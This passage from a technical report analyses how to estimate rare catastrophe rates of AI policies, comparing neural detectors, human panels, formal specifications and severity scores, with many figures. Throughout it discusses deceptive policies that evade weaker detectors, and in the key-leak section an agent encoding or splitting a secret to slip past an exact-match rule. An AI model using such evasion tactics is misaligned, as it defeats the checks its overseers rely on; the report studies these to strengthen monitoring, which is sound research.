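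If developers find such a policy, the flag probability becomes much more useful. False alarms can only raise it, so the true rate of catastrophes is at most the flag probability divided by the detection rate. For example, if the flag probability is 10⁻⁹ and the detector catches at least a tenth of catastrophes, the true rate is at most 10⁻⁸ even if every flag is false, so a flag probability this low can be reassuring. A high flag probability may mean very little, however. With the figures used earlier, the same calculation gives a limit of 1.25 × 10⁻⁴, which is correct but more than a thousand times too high to be informative.

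The Alignment Research Center says nobody currently knows how to build a detector with both properties. Its default proposal is the weaker, trusted AI system described earlier, with extra time to question the policy and run experiments. That system could also be conservative and flag any part of a plan it doesn't understand. This should help it catch more catastrophes, but it will also fail to understand a lot of a stronger system's good engineering. If it flags all of that, there may be no useful policy that rarely triggers it.

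ARC describes two ways the proposal could fail. First, the policy might be clever enough to find catastrophic actions that the detector, a weaker system, has no chance of recognising, so a deceptive policy could look benign. Even a small chance of recognising them would be enough to prevent this. Second, some harmless actions might trigger the detector, just as small changes to a picture can make an image classifier report something that isn't there. Even a benign policy might produce such actions on some inputs.

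ARC has not prioritized better detectors because it thinks it is more likely to fail at estimation than at finding a definition of catastrophe worth estimating. Its plan for improving them is to look inside the policy and distinguish actions that look benign because they are from actions the policy chose in order to look benign. This would help catch catastrophes that detectors miss, but it isn't designed to reduce false alarms, where a harmless action looks catastrophic.

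### Whether the comparison needs an accurate number

ARC's main defence is that it only wants to tell deceptive policies from benign ones. If deceptive policies cause catastrophes far more often, even a rough estimate of the rate should reveal the difference.

That depends on the false-alarm rate. The start of this report described two policies, a deceptive one that causes a catastrophe once in 10 million inputs and a benign one that does so once in a trillion. If the detector catches 80% of catastrophes, the two policies have the following flag probabilities.

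| False-alarm rate | Deceptive policy | Benign policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.0 × 10⁻¹³ | 100,000 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 795 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 9 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.08 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.0008 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0000 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0008 |

An estimator that might be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction could reliably tell the two policies apart at a false-alarm rate of 10⁻¹⁰, but not at 10⁻⁸. At 10⁻⁴, even an estimator accurate to within 1% could not do so. ARC's defence therefore works only if false alarms are much rarer than the deceptive policy's slips. ARC acknowledges that it could not tell the policies apart if actions that fool the detector were more common than those slips. The detectors measured so far raise false alarms far too often for this defence to work.

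The table also assumes that the detector has the same false-alarm rate on both policies, which is unlikely because different policies write differently. If the rate were 1.001 × 10⁻⁴ on the benign policy and 1.000 × 10⁻⁴ on the deceptive one, the benign policy would have the higher flag probability. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that, in ordinary evaluations, applying one set of error rates to two models can make the worse model look better if the judge's real error rates differ between them. This is a particular worry with a deceptive policy, which might take more care than a benign one to make its ordinary outputs look harmless.

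Another reading of ARC's defence rests on its statement that it would be enough to notice some conditions under which a policy might deliberately cause a catastrophe. Someone who found the three neurons that check whether it is 2032, and saw that they led to a plan for a doomsday device, would have good evidence of deception even if those neurons accounted for only 0.08% of the flag probability. But that evidence would come from understanding the mechanism, and the total flag probability would add almost nothing to it. To provide such evidence, an estimator would have to report which parts of the network contributed to the total, and none of the methods tested on language models so far does that.

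### A definition too demanding to meet by accident

Wu and Hilton suggest a different solution in a footnote. They say that preventing false alarms when testing for deception on a very broad distribution would require a definition of catastrophe so demanding that the model could not meet it by accident.

For the engineering assistant, the detector might flag a plan only if it contains a working design for a weapon that could kill millions, a way to obtain every part, and steps to hide the project from the assistant's supervisors. A benign assistant might occasionally write something that resembles one of these, but would hardly ever produce all three in one plan.

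A stricter definition can be worth using even if the detector then misses most catastrophes. Suppose it cuts the detection rate from 80% to 5% and the false-alarm rate from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁹. The flag probability is then 6 × 10⁻⁹ for the deceptive policy and 10⁻⁹ for the benign one, so the ratio between them rises from 1.0008 to 6.

A neural detector may not apply a stricter definition correctly. The simplest way to make a detector stricter is to raise its threshold, which helps only if real catastrophes tend to get higher scores than harmless outputs. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge scored a harmful reply above a harmless one only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack, where guessing would give 50%. All the replies in that test had already triggered another judge, so they were unusually hard to classify. But those are the cases that matter for a strict detector, which has to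 separate real catastrophes from harmless outputs that closely resemble them. Hu points out that rescaling the scores into better probability estimates leaves their order unchanged, so it would not help.

Another option is to require several detectors to agree, but this helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, and that when all the other judges failed on a reply, the remaining one did much worse than usual. Multiplying the detectors' error rates assumes their mistakes are independent, so it would make the group look far more reliable than it is. For example, it would imply that three detectors, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, would all flag only one in a million harmless outputs.

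Developers would also struggle to confirm that a strict detector was strict enough. By the 3/n formula, showing a false-alarm rate below 10⁻⁹ would take 3 billion harmless outputs with no false alarms. Measuring missed catastrophes is no easier. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) used a classifier to reject text in which someone gets injured, and estimated that about 2.2 in 100,000 of the passages it accepted still contained an injury. According to the paper, the real figure could be substantially higher, because the test set contained very few missed injuries and a few more could have changed the result. An injury in a story is also far easier to recognise than a catastrophic plan.

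The main drawback of a demanding definition is that it leaves out some harms. A detection rate of 5% might mean that the detector has a one-in-20 chance of catching any catastrophe, or that it always catches one kind and never the rest. In the second case, a deceptive assistant might never design a weapon but occasionally design a chemical plant whose safety systems will all fail in ten years. None of those plans would meet the definition, so the assistant would be flagged as often as a benign one. Broadening the definition to include unsafe plants would bring back the false alarms, because honest engineers also design plants with faults, and the detector would have to distinguish deliberate flaws from ordinary mistakes.

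## Human judges as the definition

A detector makes a mistake when it classifies an output differently from how careful people would. A tester could therefore replace the detector with a panel of people and define an output as catastrophic if the panel, following stated instructions, judges it to be. The tester has to fix who sits on the panel, what its members receive, how long they may take and how they settle disagreements. The panel then replaces C in the formula, and the tester estimates the probability that the panel judges an output catastrophic.

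The main advantage of human judges is that they keep the event close to what people mean by the word. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, the project on injuries in stories mentioned earlier, shows how much a short instruction can cover when people apply it. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation that ran the project, told its labellers to answer yes if, on the most natural reading, the last sentence of a passage introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an existing one was worse than it had seemed. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death also counted. In one passage, a man in a practice sword fight glares at his trouser leg as the cloth darkens from inside. The sentence doesn't mention blood or a wound, but a reader can tell that the sword has hit him. The researchers also wrote keyword rules, such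 as looking for "sliced" near a weapon and away from foods like bread, but used them only to find likely injuries for people to label.

A panel reading engineering plans could likewise recognise a kind of disaster that nobody had listed in advance. But it can only judge plans it understands. If nobody on the panel can follow the chemistry, it will fail to flag a plan that would poison a continent, and by this definition the plan is not a catastrophe. The Alignment Research Center has the same worry about using a weaker AI system as the detector.

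### What the verdicts cost

Showing that a rate is below one in a million takes three million outputs with no yes verdicts, by the 3/n formula. At one minute per verdict, judging them would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of full-time work for one person. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, paid its annotators $12 an hour, and at that rate the work would cost $600,000. *BabelSafe* also had ten people judge each item, which would raise the cost to $6 million.

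A person may be able to judge a sentence of fiction in a minute, but not the design of a chemical plant. If each plan took one working day, one person would need about 13,000 years to judge three million of them. Redwood's paper suggests that developers might pay people to examine a few tens of thousands of outputs during training, but could not do the same for hundreds of millions in deployment.

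Better sampling can reduce the number of verdicts needed, provided the judge only has to give verdicts on finished outputs. For example, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling with about 500 replies per request. A panel could judge the replies to one request in a little over eight hours, but all 313 requests would take about 2,600 hours.

Methods that analyse the detector itself need more than its verdicts. The random walk through inputs follows a gradient, which nobody can compute through a person. ARC's analysis needs a neural network's weights, and with human judges these are available only for the policy. The analysis could then at best describe the distribution of the policy's plans, not the share of them that the panel would call catastrophic.

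A person may not give the same answer twice. A tester can rerun a neural detector with the same settings, but can't return a labeller to the state they were in before reading the plan. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert segment three Sumerian myths and label each segment's function, in sessions months apart. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently in every myth. Raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) were more consistent. They rated the similarity of pairs of responses on a five-point scale, and when they rated the same pair again after a long delay, no rating changed by more than one point. Neither task involved safety, and even a one-point change would reverse a yes-or-no verdict if it crossed the threshold.

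### How often safety raters disagree

Researchers often measure agreement between two raters with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e),

where a is the share of items on which the raters agree and e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Specialists can agree well. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, annotators with backgrounds in AI safety had an average kappa of 0.85 on one group of tasks and 0.74 on another. On malicious image edits it fell to 0.63, because they could not always tell the intent from the edited image alone.

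How much judges agree also depends on the question. The annotators in *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026) had kappas of 0.74 to 0.82 on whether a model had explicitly refused a request. Their kappas were 0.49 to 0.61 on whether it had given substantive help or only cautious, partial help, and 0.16 to 0.50 on a five-point scale. A catastrophe panel would mostly face questions like the one about substantive help, since it has to decide how far a plan would get someone towards a disaster.

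Disagreement between raters can change the measured rate of harm a great deal. Raters for *DisaBench* (2026), which tests language models for harms to disabled people, had an average kappa of 0.31 on whether a response was harmful, and disagreed on 143 of 525 responses. Among the responses they agreed on, 17.5% were harmful. A fifth rater then judged 57 of the disputed responses harmful, which brought the overall rate to 23.6%. That rate would have been about 13% if none of the disputed responses had counted as harmful, and 40% if all of them had.

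Changing one member of a panel can have a similar effect. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of items, while the two returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. Adding more people doesn't necessarily solve this, because their disagreement depends partly on who they are. *PluriHarms* (2026) collected 15,000 ratings of 150 prompts from 100 people and found that disagreement varied systematically with traits such as education and experience of toxic behaviour. A larger panel with the same mix of people would give a more stable answer, but changing the mix might change the answer.

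Written rules also leave room for disagreement. BabelSafe gave its annotators the relevant safety rule with each item, yet their individual judgments of model responses matched the benchmark's labels only 72.6% of the time. A language model produced those labels, so some of the mismatches may be the model's mistakes.

A panel may judge some models' outputs more consistently than others'. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), agreement on harm, measured by a statistic similar to kappa, was 0.818 for the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.534 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5.

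All these studies concern fairly common harms. When harms are rare, two raters can agree on almost every output without agreeing on which ones are harmful. If each rater flags one output in 1,000, but never the same one, they agree on 99.8% of outputs and have a kappa of about zero. Redwood's labellers disagreed on 0.391% of ordinary passages, which was low enough for a task in which 2.4% of passages contained an injury. If the event happened once in a million passages and the labellers disagreed just as often, there would be almost 4,000 disputed passages for every real case.

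### Training a classifier to stand in for people

Redwood's project was an early attempt to train a network to imitate human judges, who are too slow to check every output. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, proposed it, and its assumptions resemble ARC's, with people as the detector. In Redwood's version, a language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. If the new sentence seemed to contain an injury, a classifier rejected it and the language model tried again.

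Over 100 people labelled about 390,000 passages, but 25 of them supplied more than 95% of the labels. Labellers could answer "unsure", and training treated that answer as an injury. Each version of the classifier learned from 166,210 passages. The first version used only the story data, and later versions replaced some of it with attacks, which were passages meant to contain an injury that the classifier would miss. Contractors wrote some attacks by hand, and GPT-3 paraphrased these to produce more. Contractors wrote other attacks with a tool that suggested words to lower the classifier's score.

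The team set the thresholds at 0.0017 to 0.0021 on a scale from 0 to 1, the lowest at which people still liked the accepted sentences almost as much as unfiltered ones. The team then tested each version on 100,033 new passages. Two people labelled each passage, and a third settled any disagreement.

| Training data | Injuries missed | Harmless passages flagged | Estimated injury rate after filtering |
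|---|---|---|---|
| Stories only | 2 of 2,447 | 25.5% | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| + handwritten attacks | 3 of 2,447 | 27.0% | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| + paraphrased attacks | 2 of 2,447 | 27.8% | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| + tool-assisted attacks | 2 of 2,447 | 24.5% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

Even the first version cut the injury rate by a factor of about 800. Training on attacks made no measurable difference on ordinary passages, since the 95% interval for every version includes zero and extends to at least 5.6 × 10⁻⁵. The training did make the classifier harder to fool. Contractors using the tool needed 26 minutes per successful attack on the last version, compared with 13 on the first. Most of their successful attacks were borderline, but *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* reports that the researchers could use the tool to write more blatant ones, with direct injuries.

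These classifiers were good filters, but none would work as a definition of injury. They flagged about a quarter of harmless passages, so their flag probabilities were more than ten times the rate of injuries people found. These false flags mattered little in a story generator, which could write another sentence, but they would make an estimate of the flag probability almost useless as a measure of injuries.

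The human labels were also unreliable for measuring such low rates. The last version missed two injuries, and both were debatable. In one, a character tells another, "You didn't look so good last time I saw you", which could mean that he had been hurt, ill or drunk. The other was a vague remark about somebody's past life, which implies a death. If the labellers had decided that neither passage described an injury, the estimated failure rate would have been zero.

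The team had hoped to build a system that never produced an injury, as far as anyone could tell, but later said it had fallen well short. It moved on to simpler tasks that a program can check. It also suggested counting only vividly described injuries, so that a model could not fail just by misunderstanding a sentence. This resembles Wu and Hilton's idea of a definition too demanding to meet by accident. The paper recommended trying adaptive multilevel splitting to measure very low failure rates, and other researchers have since applied it to language models.

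Redwood also wanted to train models against situations nobody can produce an example of, such as inputs whose hash begins with 80 zeros. ARC expects its estimation methods to help with such cases. Some projects have reversed the roles of people and machines. In BabelSafe, a language model labels the data and people check a sample of 80 items in each language.

### Letting people check the flags

People can also check a sample of what a detector flags while a machine handles the rare part of the problem. The tester first estimates the flag probability, then draws a sample of flagged outputs and asks the panel about each one. The probability that an output is both flagged and confirmed is

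confirmed rate = flag probability × share of flagged outputs that the panel confirms.

Suppose the flag probability is 2 × 10⁻⁶ and the panel confirms 60 of 400 flagged outputs, or 15%. The rate of confirmed catastrophes is 3 × 10⁻⁷. At a minute each, judging the 400 outputs takes less than seven hours. Without the detector, people would have to read about 200 million outputs to find 60 catastrophes, which would take more than three million hours.

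With 400 verdicts, chance alone leaves the confirmed share uncertain, between about 12% and 19%. Disagreement between raters adds to this, because flagged outputs are likely to be harder to judge than ordinary ones. Redwood's labellers disagreed on 10.2% of the passages written to fool the classifier, about 26 times as often as on ordinary passages. If two raters both confirmed 45 of the 400 outputs and split on another 40, the share would be anywhere from 11% to 21%, depending on how the panel settled the disputes. Any error in the machine's estimate of the flag probability also changes the confirmed rate by the same factor.

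The 15% is also correct only if the flagged outputs appear in the sample in their natural proportions. Importance sampling changes those proportions, so the tester has to use its weights again, dividing the total weight of the confirmed outputs by the total weight of all 400. If the confirmed outputs have four times the weight of the others on average, the share is 41%, and if they have a quarter of the weight, it is about 4%. The same 400 verdicts would give a confirmed rate of 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ in the first case and 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ in the second.

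Very unequal weights make single verdicts too important. Redwood's estimates of the injury rate after filtering used weights between 1 and 100, because the generator rarely produced an acceptable sentence for some story openings and the test set would otherwise have undercounted those openings. Among 400 flagged outputs, if one had a weight of 100 and the rest had a weight of 1, one person's verdict on the heavily weighted output would move the share by 20 percentage points.

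Catastrophes that the detector doesn't flag never reach the panel, so the confirmed rate is a lower limit on the rate at which the panel would say yes. People could also read a sample of unflagged outputs, but finding no catastrophes in 30,000 of them would only show that the rate of missed catastrophes is probably below 10⁻⁴. That limit is over 300 times the confirmed rate in the example. Redwood could count its classifier's misses only because injuries were common enough for people to find more than 2,000 of them by reading everything.

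The panel also needs outputs to read, and methods that don't search for inputs can't supply them. If such a method estimated a policy's flag probability at 10⁻⁹, the tester might have no plans to give the panel.

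## Formal specifications as the definition

A panel can judge only the outputs it sees. If people write down a rule in advance, a program can apply it to any output, and people can work out what the rule implies for outputs nobody has seen.

Researchers call both neural detectors and written rules "formal", but they mean different things by it. Wu and Hilton ask for a "formal boolean property" of the output, and anything a program can compute qualifies, including GPT-4's verdict on whether code has bugs. Engineers who verify software also expect to be able to read the property, so they write it in logic or code that a colleague can examine and dispute. A formal specification in this second sense has to be both computable and readable. A neural detector is computable but doesn't qualify, because nobody can read the rule from its billions of weights. The rule "Never cause large-scale harm"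 is readable but doesn't qualify either, because a computer can't apply it without something to interpret the words.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) ranks ways of specifying safety from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded, not by how likely it is to succeed. A pool of human judges is at level 1. A rule in ordinary language that a black-box AI system interprets is at level 2, and ARC's detector probably belongs there. Handwritten formal rules for limited properties are at level 3. A level 7 specification would capture everything people want in every situation, and nobody knows how to write one.

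### From forbidden strings to rules about sequences

The simplest specification forbids a string. A program searches the output for the string and returns 1 if it finds it.

Another kind of rule runs the output. If a policy writes code to sort lists in descending order, the rule could run the code on 1,000 lists and flag it if any result is out of order or takes more than ten seconds. The time limit is necessary because some programs never stop. This rule would catch code that sorts the wrong way, but not code that fails only on lists longer than any of the 1,000.

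Dalrymple and colleagues describe a more demanding rule for an AI system that translates programs between languages. The translation must behave like the original on every permitted input and avoid specified security flaws. A proof can establish this, but testing can't, because even a function of one 64-bit number has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs.

Agents act many times, and whether an action is harmful may depend on what came before it. *Temporal logic* is a language for rules about the order of events. Suppose an agent that has read a confidential file must not email anyone outside the company until a manager approves. The rule is

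G(read → (¬send W approve)).

G means "at every step", the arrow means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". The expression "a W b" means that a stays true until b happens, or forever if b never happens. An agent complies with the rule if it reads, gets approval and then sends, but breaks it if it reads, sends and then gets approval.

A program can check such a rule before each action. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a procedure that allows a language model's tool call only if the record of actions would still comply afterwards. If the model doesn't produce a compliant call within a fixed number of attempts, the procedure issues an error call that does nothing. The paper proves that every call keeps a compliant record compliant, so an agent that starts with one never breaks the rule, whatever the model's weights.

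There is no probability left to estimate for that rule. The remaining risk comes from what the rule leaves out. For example, if it covers only the email tool, it won't stop an agent from summarising the confidential file in a chat with a customer. An agent that issues only error calls also complies, even when doing nothing is dangerous.

Someone also has to translate the company's policy into logic. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) cites nl2spec, a tool that uses language models to help translate ordinary language into temporal logic. People still need to check the result. For example, the formula above lets one approval cover every later email until the agent next reads a confidential file, which may not be what the company meant.

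A rule about quantities can also give a score for how far the system stayed within the limit or went past it. Suppose an AI system controls a reactor whose temperature must always stay below 300 degrees. The *signed distance from violation* is the limit minus the highest reading. Readings of 250, 280 and 295 give +5, so the system narrowly complied. Readings of 250, 310 and 290 give −10, which is a violation. If two conditions must both hold, the score is the smaller of the two distances. When the distances are in different units, such as degrees and units of pressure, someone must first decide how to compare them.

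Adaptive multilevel splitting needs a graded score and could use this distance to set its levels. But the email rule has no natural distance. The rule gives the same result for an agent that reads the file and almost sends it as for one that never considers sending it.

### One leak, defined two ways

Suppose the event is "the agent leaks a secret key", where the key is a random string of 32 hexadecimal characters. A written rule could flag any outgoing message that contains the key.

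There are 16³², or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible keys. A 1,000-character message has 969 places where the key could start, so if its author knows nothing about the key, the probability that the message contains it is at most 969/(3.4 × 10³⁸), or about 3 × 10⁻³⁶, whatever the message is about. This calculation requires no labelled outputs, whereas confirming even a false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁹ for a neural detector would take billions of them.

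The rule misses the key if the agent reverses it, puts spaces between the characters or spells out the digits as words. Extra checks could cover these cases. Even with a million ways of decoding each message, the rule's false-alarm rate would be only about 3 × 10⁻³⁰. But it is hard to think of every code in advance. An agent could invent a new one, or send half the key on Monday and the other half on Friday.

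A neural detector might detect a key spelled out by the first letters of a strange poem. But it would also flag some harmless text that looks like a key, such as the sample keys in software manuals.

Suppose the agent leaks the key in one message in 10 million, and copies it exactly in 60% of those leaks. The written rule then has a flag probability of 6 × 10⁻⁸, which is 40% below the true leak rate, and every flag is correct. A neural detector that catches 95% of leaks, but also flags one harmless message in 100,000, has a flag probability of about 1.01 × 10⁻⁵. That is about 100 times the true leak rate, and less than 1% of its flags are correct.

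However, the written rule is much less useful if the agent tries to hide its leaks. If a deceptive agent always encodes the key, its flag probability under the written rule is practically zero, the same as for an agent that never leaks. An ARC researcher has said that a detector would be good enough if it had at least a one-in-a-million chance of catching any particular catastrophe. The written rule falls short of this because an exact match has essentially no chance of catching an encoded key. The neural detector could catch one, but it raises so many false alarms that its flag probability would hardly distinguish the two agents either.

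The written rule can also flag messages that aren't leaks. The agent may have to send the key to a server to log in, so the rule needs a list of permitted recipients. Some leaks don't include the key, such as when the agent tells a stranger which drawer contains a printed copy. To count that as a leak, a rule would need a prediction of what the stranger will do.

### Adding a model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues want to include such predictions. Their proposal, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically what would happen after each of the AI system's outputs. A *safety specification* defines which of those effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof, or some other quantitative guarantee, that the system meets the specification in that world model. They point out that without a world model, a verifier can check only how outputs relate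 to inputs, but people often care about outcomes.

Dalrymple and colleagues base their case for formal specifications on the weakness of testing. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day. Someone could also plant a trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect. They compare this with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

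This comparison is a better argument for theory than for proof. Andrew Dickson notes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that structural engineers use their models to estimate how likely a bridge is to fail, and that these estimates are not guarantees.

Any guarantee also depends on the world model's accuracy. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million and 1,000 steps, this bound still allows a failure rate of about 0.1%. Lowering that to one in a billion would require an ε of about 10⁻¹², and a proof inside the model can't show that the model is that accurate.

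However, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, explains that the model can be deliberately vague as long as its claims are true. For example, it might include only the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could specify a set of things a person might do, and the verifier would have to show that the system is safe for all of them.

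If a plan involves asking a supplier for a restricted chemical, for instance, the model could include both a yes and a no, and the plan would have to be safe either way. But the more behaviours a model includes, the fewer plans anyone can prove safe. If it included everything people might do with a chemistry answer, hardly any useful answer could be proved safe.

### Certified bounds and best guesses

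*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* distinguishes several kinds of guarantee. A yes-or-no proof might establish that two subsystems never run at the same time. A *certified bound* might establish that the chance of overheating is at most 1%. A weaker guarantee, such as naive sampling provides, is that an estimate will approach the right answer as the computer runs for longer. The paper warns that nobody can trust such an estimate at any given moment, because it may have missed a whole type of failure.

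ARC instead wants a *best guess*, which may be too high or too low. One of its researchers said ARC doesn't think certified estimates are feasible in general. He compared ARC's Gaussian method with *interval propagation*, which calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values each activation could have. He said that certifying ARC's estimates in a similar way would make them very broad very quickly.

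For example, suppose a network starts with two numbers, u and v, each between −1 and 1, and every layer replaces them with (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2. Every two layers restore the original numbers, so after 20 layers both are still between −1 and 1. Interval propagation assumes the worst case in every layer and ignores the relationship between the two numbers, so the range grows by a factor of √2 at each layer. After 20 layers, the certified range is from −1,024 to 1,024.

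If a detector flags values of u above 5, these bounds can't rule out a flag. If u and v start out independent and evenly spread between −1 and 1, the Gaussian method gives a standard deviation of 0.58 at every layer and a flag probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. The true probability is 0, so this estimate is close, but it doesn't prove that a flag is impossible. Other certification methods get narrower bounds by tracking some relationships between activations, but they need more computation.

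The ARC researcher acknowledged that it is hard to know whether a best guess is reasonable, especially if developers train a policy to lower it. Training might lower the guess without making the policy safer. For example, two dangerous features might become more likely to occur together while the estimator still treats them as independent. Training against a certified bound doesn't have this problem, because if the bound falls to one in a billion, the flag probability can be no higher than that.

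Either approach can be used with either kind of definition. A verifier could try to certify how often a neural detector flags a policy's outputs, and an estimator could approximate how often an agent breaks a written rule. But with a written rule, people can read what the verifier has proved. A proof that a detector with billions of weights never returns 1 is reassuring only if people trust the detector. A written rule also usually takes much less calculation than a neural detector, so it should widen the bounds less, although the verifier still has to carry them through every layer of the policy.

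### Whether anyone can specify harm

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications become harder to write as AI systems become more general. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. "Harm" is also vague, so people disagree about borderline cases.

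If a specification replaces harm with something easier to measure, the measure may work well in normal situations but stop working once a system optimises for it. This risk is known as Goodhart's law. For example, a system might meet a specification based on the number of complaints by making complaints harder to file.

Dickson considers what it would take to prove that a DNA sequence is harmless. He argues that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect someone would require simulating the whole human body, with its estimated 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Misinformation is hard even to define, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context.

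A reader replied that Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested narrower goals, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This is much more realistic, but it has the same weakness as searching for an exact copy of a key, because a new pathogen wouldn't be on the list.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* also argues for narrower specifications, which would define the situations a system must avoid without trying to capture everything people value. In one design, the verifier checks that a simple backup controller could still return the system to safety, rather than checking directly that a more advanced controller is safe. This requires looking only a couple of steps ahead. The design could work well for a reactor with a reliable shutdown procedure. It is less useful for a leaked key or a published weapon design, because a backup controller can't undo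 the disclosure.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop that produced the first draft of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, is much more sceptical. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said that one proposal involving DNA would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Commenting on the defence, he complained that advocates discuss closed, well-understood domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but current and near-future AI in general when arguing that guarantees are important. He called the programme "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration project. Another commenter asked how anyone would specify that an AI system must not exploit human psychology.

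The guarantee for agents' tool calls is real, but it applies to what Hatfield-Dodds describes as a closed domain. The rule covers a known set of tools and the order in which an agent uses them, but not the effects on people.

In the preprint *What is Harm?*, Young (2025) argues from information theory that no specification of harm can be complete if harm is defined outside the specification. But estimating a probability doesn't require a complete specification. An incomplete rule with no false alarms still gives a lower limit on the rate of catastrophes, which may be enough to show that a policy is dangerous but not that it is safe.

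### Neural networks inside the specification

A specification can also use a neural network for just the concepts that people can't write down. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a network f that controls a car using images from its camera. The car must slow down whenever a stop sign appears, but nobody can list every pattern of pixels that makes up a stop sign. They suggest training a second network, g, to recognise stop signs, and writing the rule as

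if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate.

They call g a *specification network*. People can read the rest of the rule and test g on thousands of photographs of stop signs, but nobody can test a catastrophe detector on that many real catastrophes. Dalrymple and colleagues put specifications of this kind at level 4, above human judges and black-box AI interpreters.

Xie and colleagues check such a rule by converting both networks into a set of equations. Each unit becomes a variable, and each ReLU becomes two cases, one for positive inputs and one for the rest. A program called a solver then searches for an image that satisfies all the equations but breaks the rule. If no such image exists, the rule holds for every possible image. Otherwise, the solver produces a counterexample.

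"Every possible image" includes a lot of meaningless noise. Xie and colleagues therefore use another network, an *autoencoder*, which learns to reproduce realistic images and does worse on unrealistic ones. They apply the rule only to images that the autoencoder reproduces closely. When they ran a test on handwritten digits without this restriction, they couldn't find any counterexamples that looked like the original data.

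They ran 2,200 checks on networks that classified digits or German traffic signs, and nearly all finished within the 30-minute limit. For traffic signs, they proved that whenever the specification network recognised a particular sign, the main network classified it correctly. They think the images' low resolution (16 by 16 pixels) may explain this success. For digits, every check that finished found a counterexample. All the networks were tiny, with at most three hidden layers of 35 units each, so these results are no evidence that the method would work on a language model.

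ARC's composed function fits the same framework. If f is the policy and g is the detector, the rule is that g never returns 1 on f's output. Proving this would show that the flag probability is exactly 0. If the rule fails, the solver produces one flagged input but no estimate of how common such inputs are. A policy that fails on one input in a trillion therefore gets the same result as one that fails on half of all inputs.

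Any mistakes g makes also become part of the rule. If g doesn't recognise a stop sign behind a branch, the car can drive past it without breaking the rule. To avoid systematic errors, Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f and preferably giving it a different design. They also suggest that regulators could provide standard specification networks.

A detector for the leaked key could also combine a neural network with a written rule. The network would read each message and, if the message seemed likely to contain a hidden key, write a short program to decode it. The rule would then run that program on the message and flag the message only if the result contained the real key. This could catch codes that nobody had listed, without raising false alarms on sample keys from manuals. The network must not have access to the real key, or it could write a program that prints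 the key regardless of the message.

The combination works because a program can easily recognise the key once the network has found a way to decode it. If a network predicted that a chemical plant's safety systems would fail in ten years, it could output its reasoning, but no equally simple program could check whether the prediction was right.

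## Severity scores as the definition

A neural detector, a panel of people and a written rule all return yes or no, so a plan that would injure ten people counts the same as a plan that would poison a city. A *severity score*, s(y), gives each output y a number for how bad it is, with 0 for a harmless output. The Alignment Research Center's definition of catastrophe sets a threshold somewhere on such a scale.

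Suppose the score is the number of people an output would seriously harm. Policies A and B each produce a harmful output with probability 10⁻⁶. Each harmful output from A harms 10 people. For B, 99% of harmful outputs also harm 10 people each, but the other 1% harm 100,000 each. A detector that flags any harm has the same probability of flagging an output from either policy, so estimating that probability more accurately would not show that B is far more dangerous.

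### Exceedance, expected severity and the worst cases

The simplest number to compute from a severity score is the *exceedance probability*, Pr[s(M(x)) > t], the chance that an output's severity is above a threshold t. With t = 1,000 people, it is 0 for A and 10⁻⁸ for B.

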